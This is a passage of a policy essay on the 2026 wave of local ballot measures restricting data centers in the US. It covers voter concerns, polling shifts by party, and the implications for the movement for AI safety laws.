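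In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first place in the country to adopt a ballot measure limiting data centers, according to Pluribus News' *Data center opposition spurs local ballot measures*. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted 86 to 14 percent to ban them, which stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

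Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local data center measures on the ballot in 10 states on November 3. The industry won one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere else either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a wider range of measures. In Ohio, which had 21 measures, Granville, Piqua and several other towns approved complete bans, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were advisory. One in Wisconsin requires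 voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million, so they could still allow a data center.

Opponents of data centers mostly talked about utility bills, water and pollution. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door. Trapnell adds noise and land use, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions local control and AI's effect on the economy. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. Only 12 percent supported a data center if it would add $50 to monthly energy prices.

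The 40 wins out of 41 exaggerate how united the public is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to Trapnell.

This resistance also looks less elite-led than the campaign against Iowa's judges. Citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures, and Mahoney traces the wider movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Donor records would be a better test of who was behind the November campaigns.

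Ontario's wind farms are the closest parallel, since people there also turned against something they could see from their homes. But the Liberals lost votes over the turbines only within three kilometers of them, while most Americans now object to a data center in their area, even if none is planned. Electricity bills may explain part of the difference, because a data center can raise costs for customers far away. News coverage and the midterm campaigns must have spread the opposition too.

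A 12-point shift on an identical question is the closest thing to a mass opinion backlash in any of the AI fights. Annenberg has published only two readings, so we don't know whether the shift will last. People were reacting to the building permits and tax breaks the industry had won, and the shift had little to do with the industry's victories over AI safety bills.

Data centers could still divide the parties over AI. Democrats in Texas campaigned against the tax exemption and for a moratorium, and in Ohio Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". President Trump defended the industry, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

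Republican voters had not followed him by midsummer. In Annenberg's surveys, their opposition to local data centers rose from 39 to 54 percent, a slightly larger increase than among Democrats. Some Republican politicians shifted in the same direction. McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026) calls Texas governor Greg Abbott the chief example of leaders who changed course.

The movement for AI safety laws can't count on voters who oppose data centers. A town that bans data centers gets cleaner air and perhaps lower bills. Under the thermostatic model, its residents should then want less further action, even though the company can train the same AI model at a data center somewhere else.
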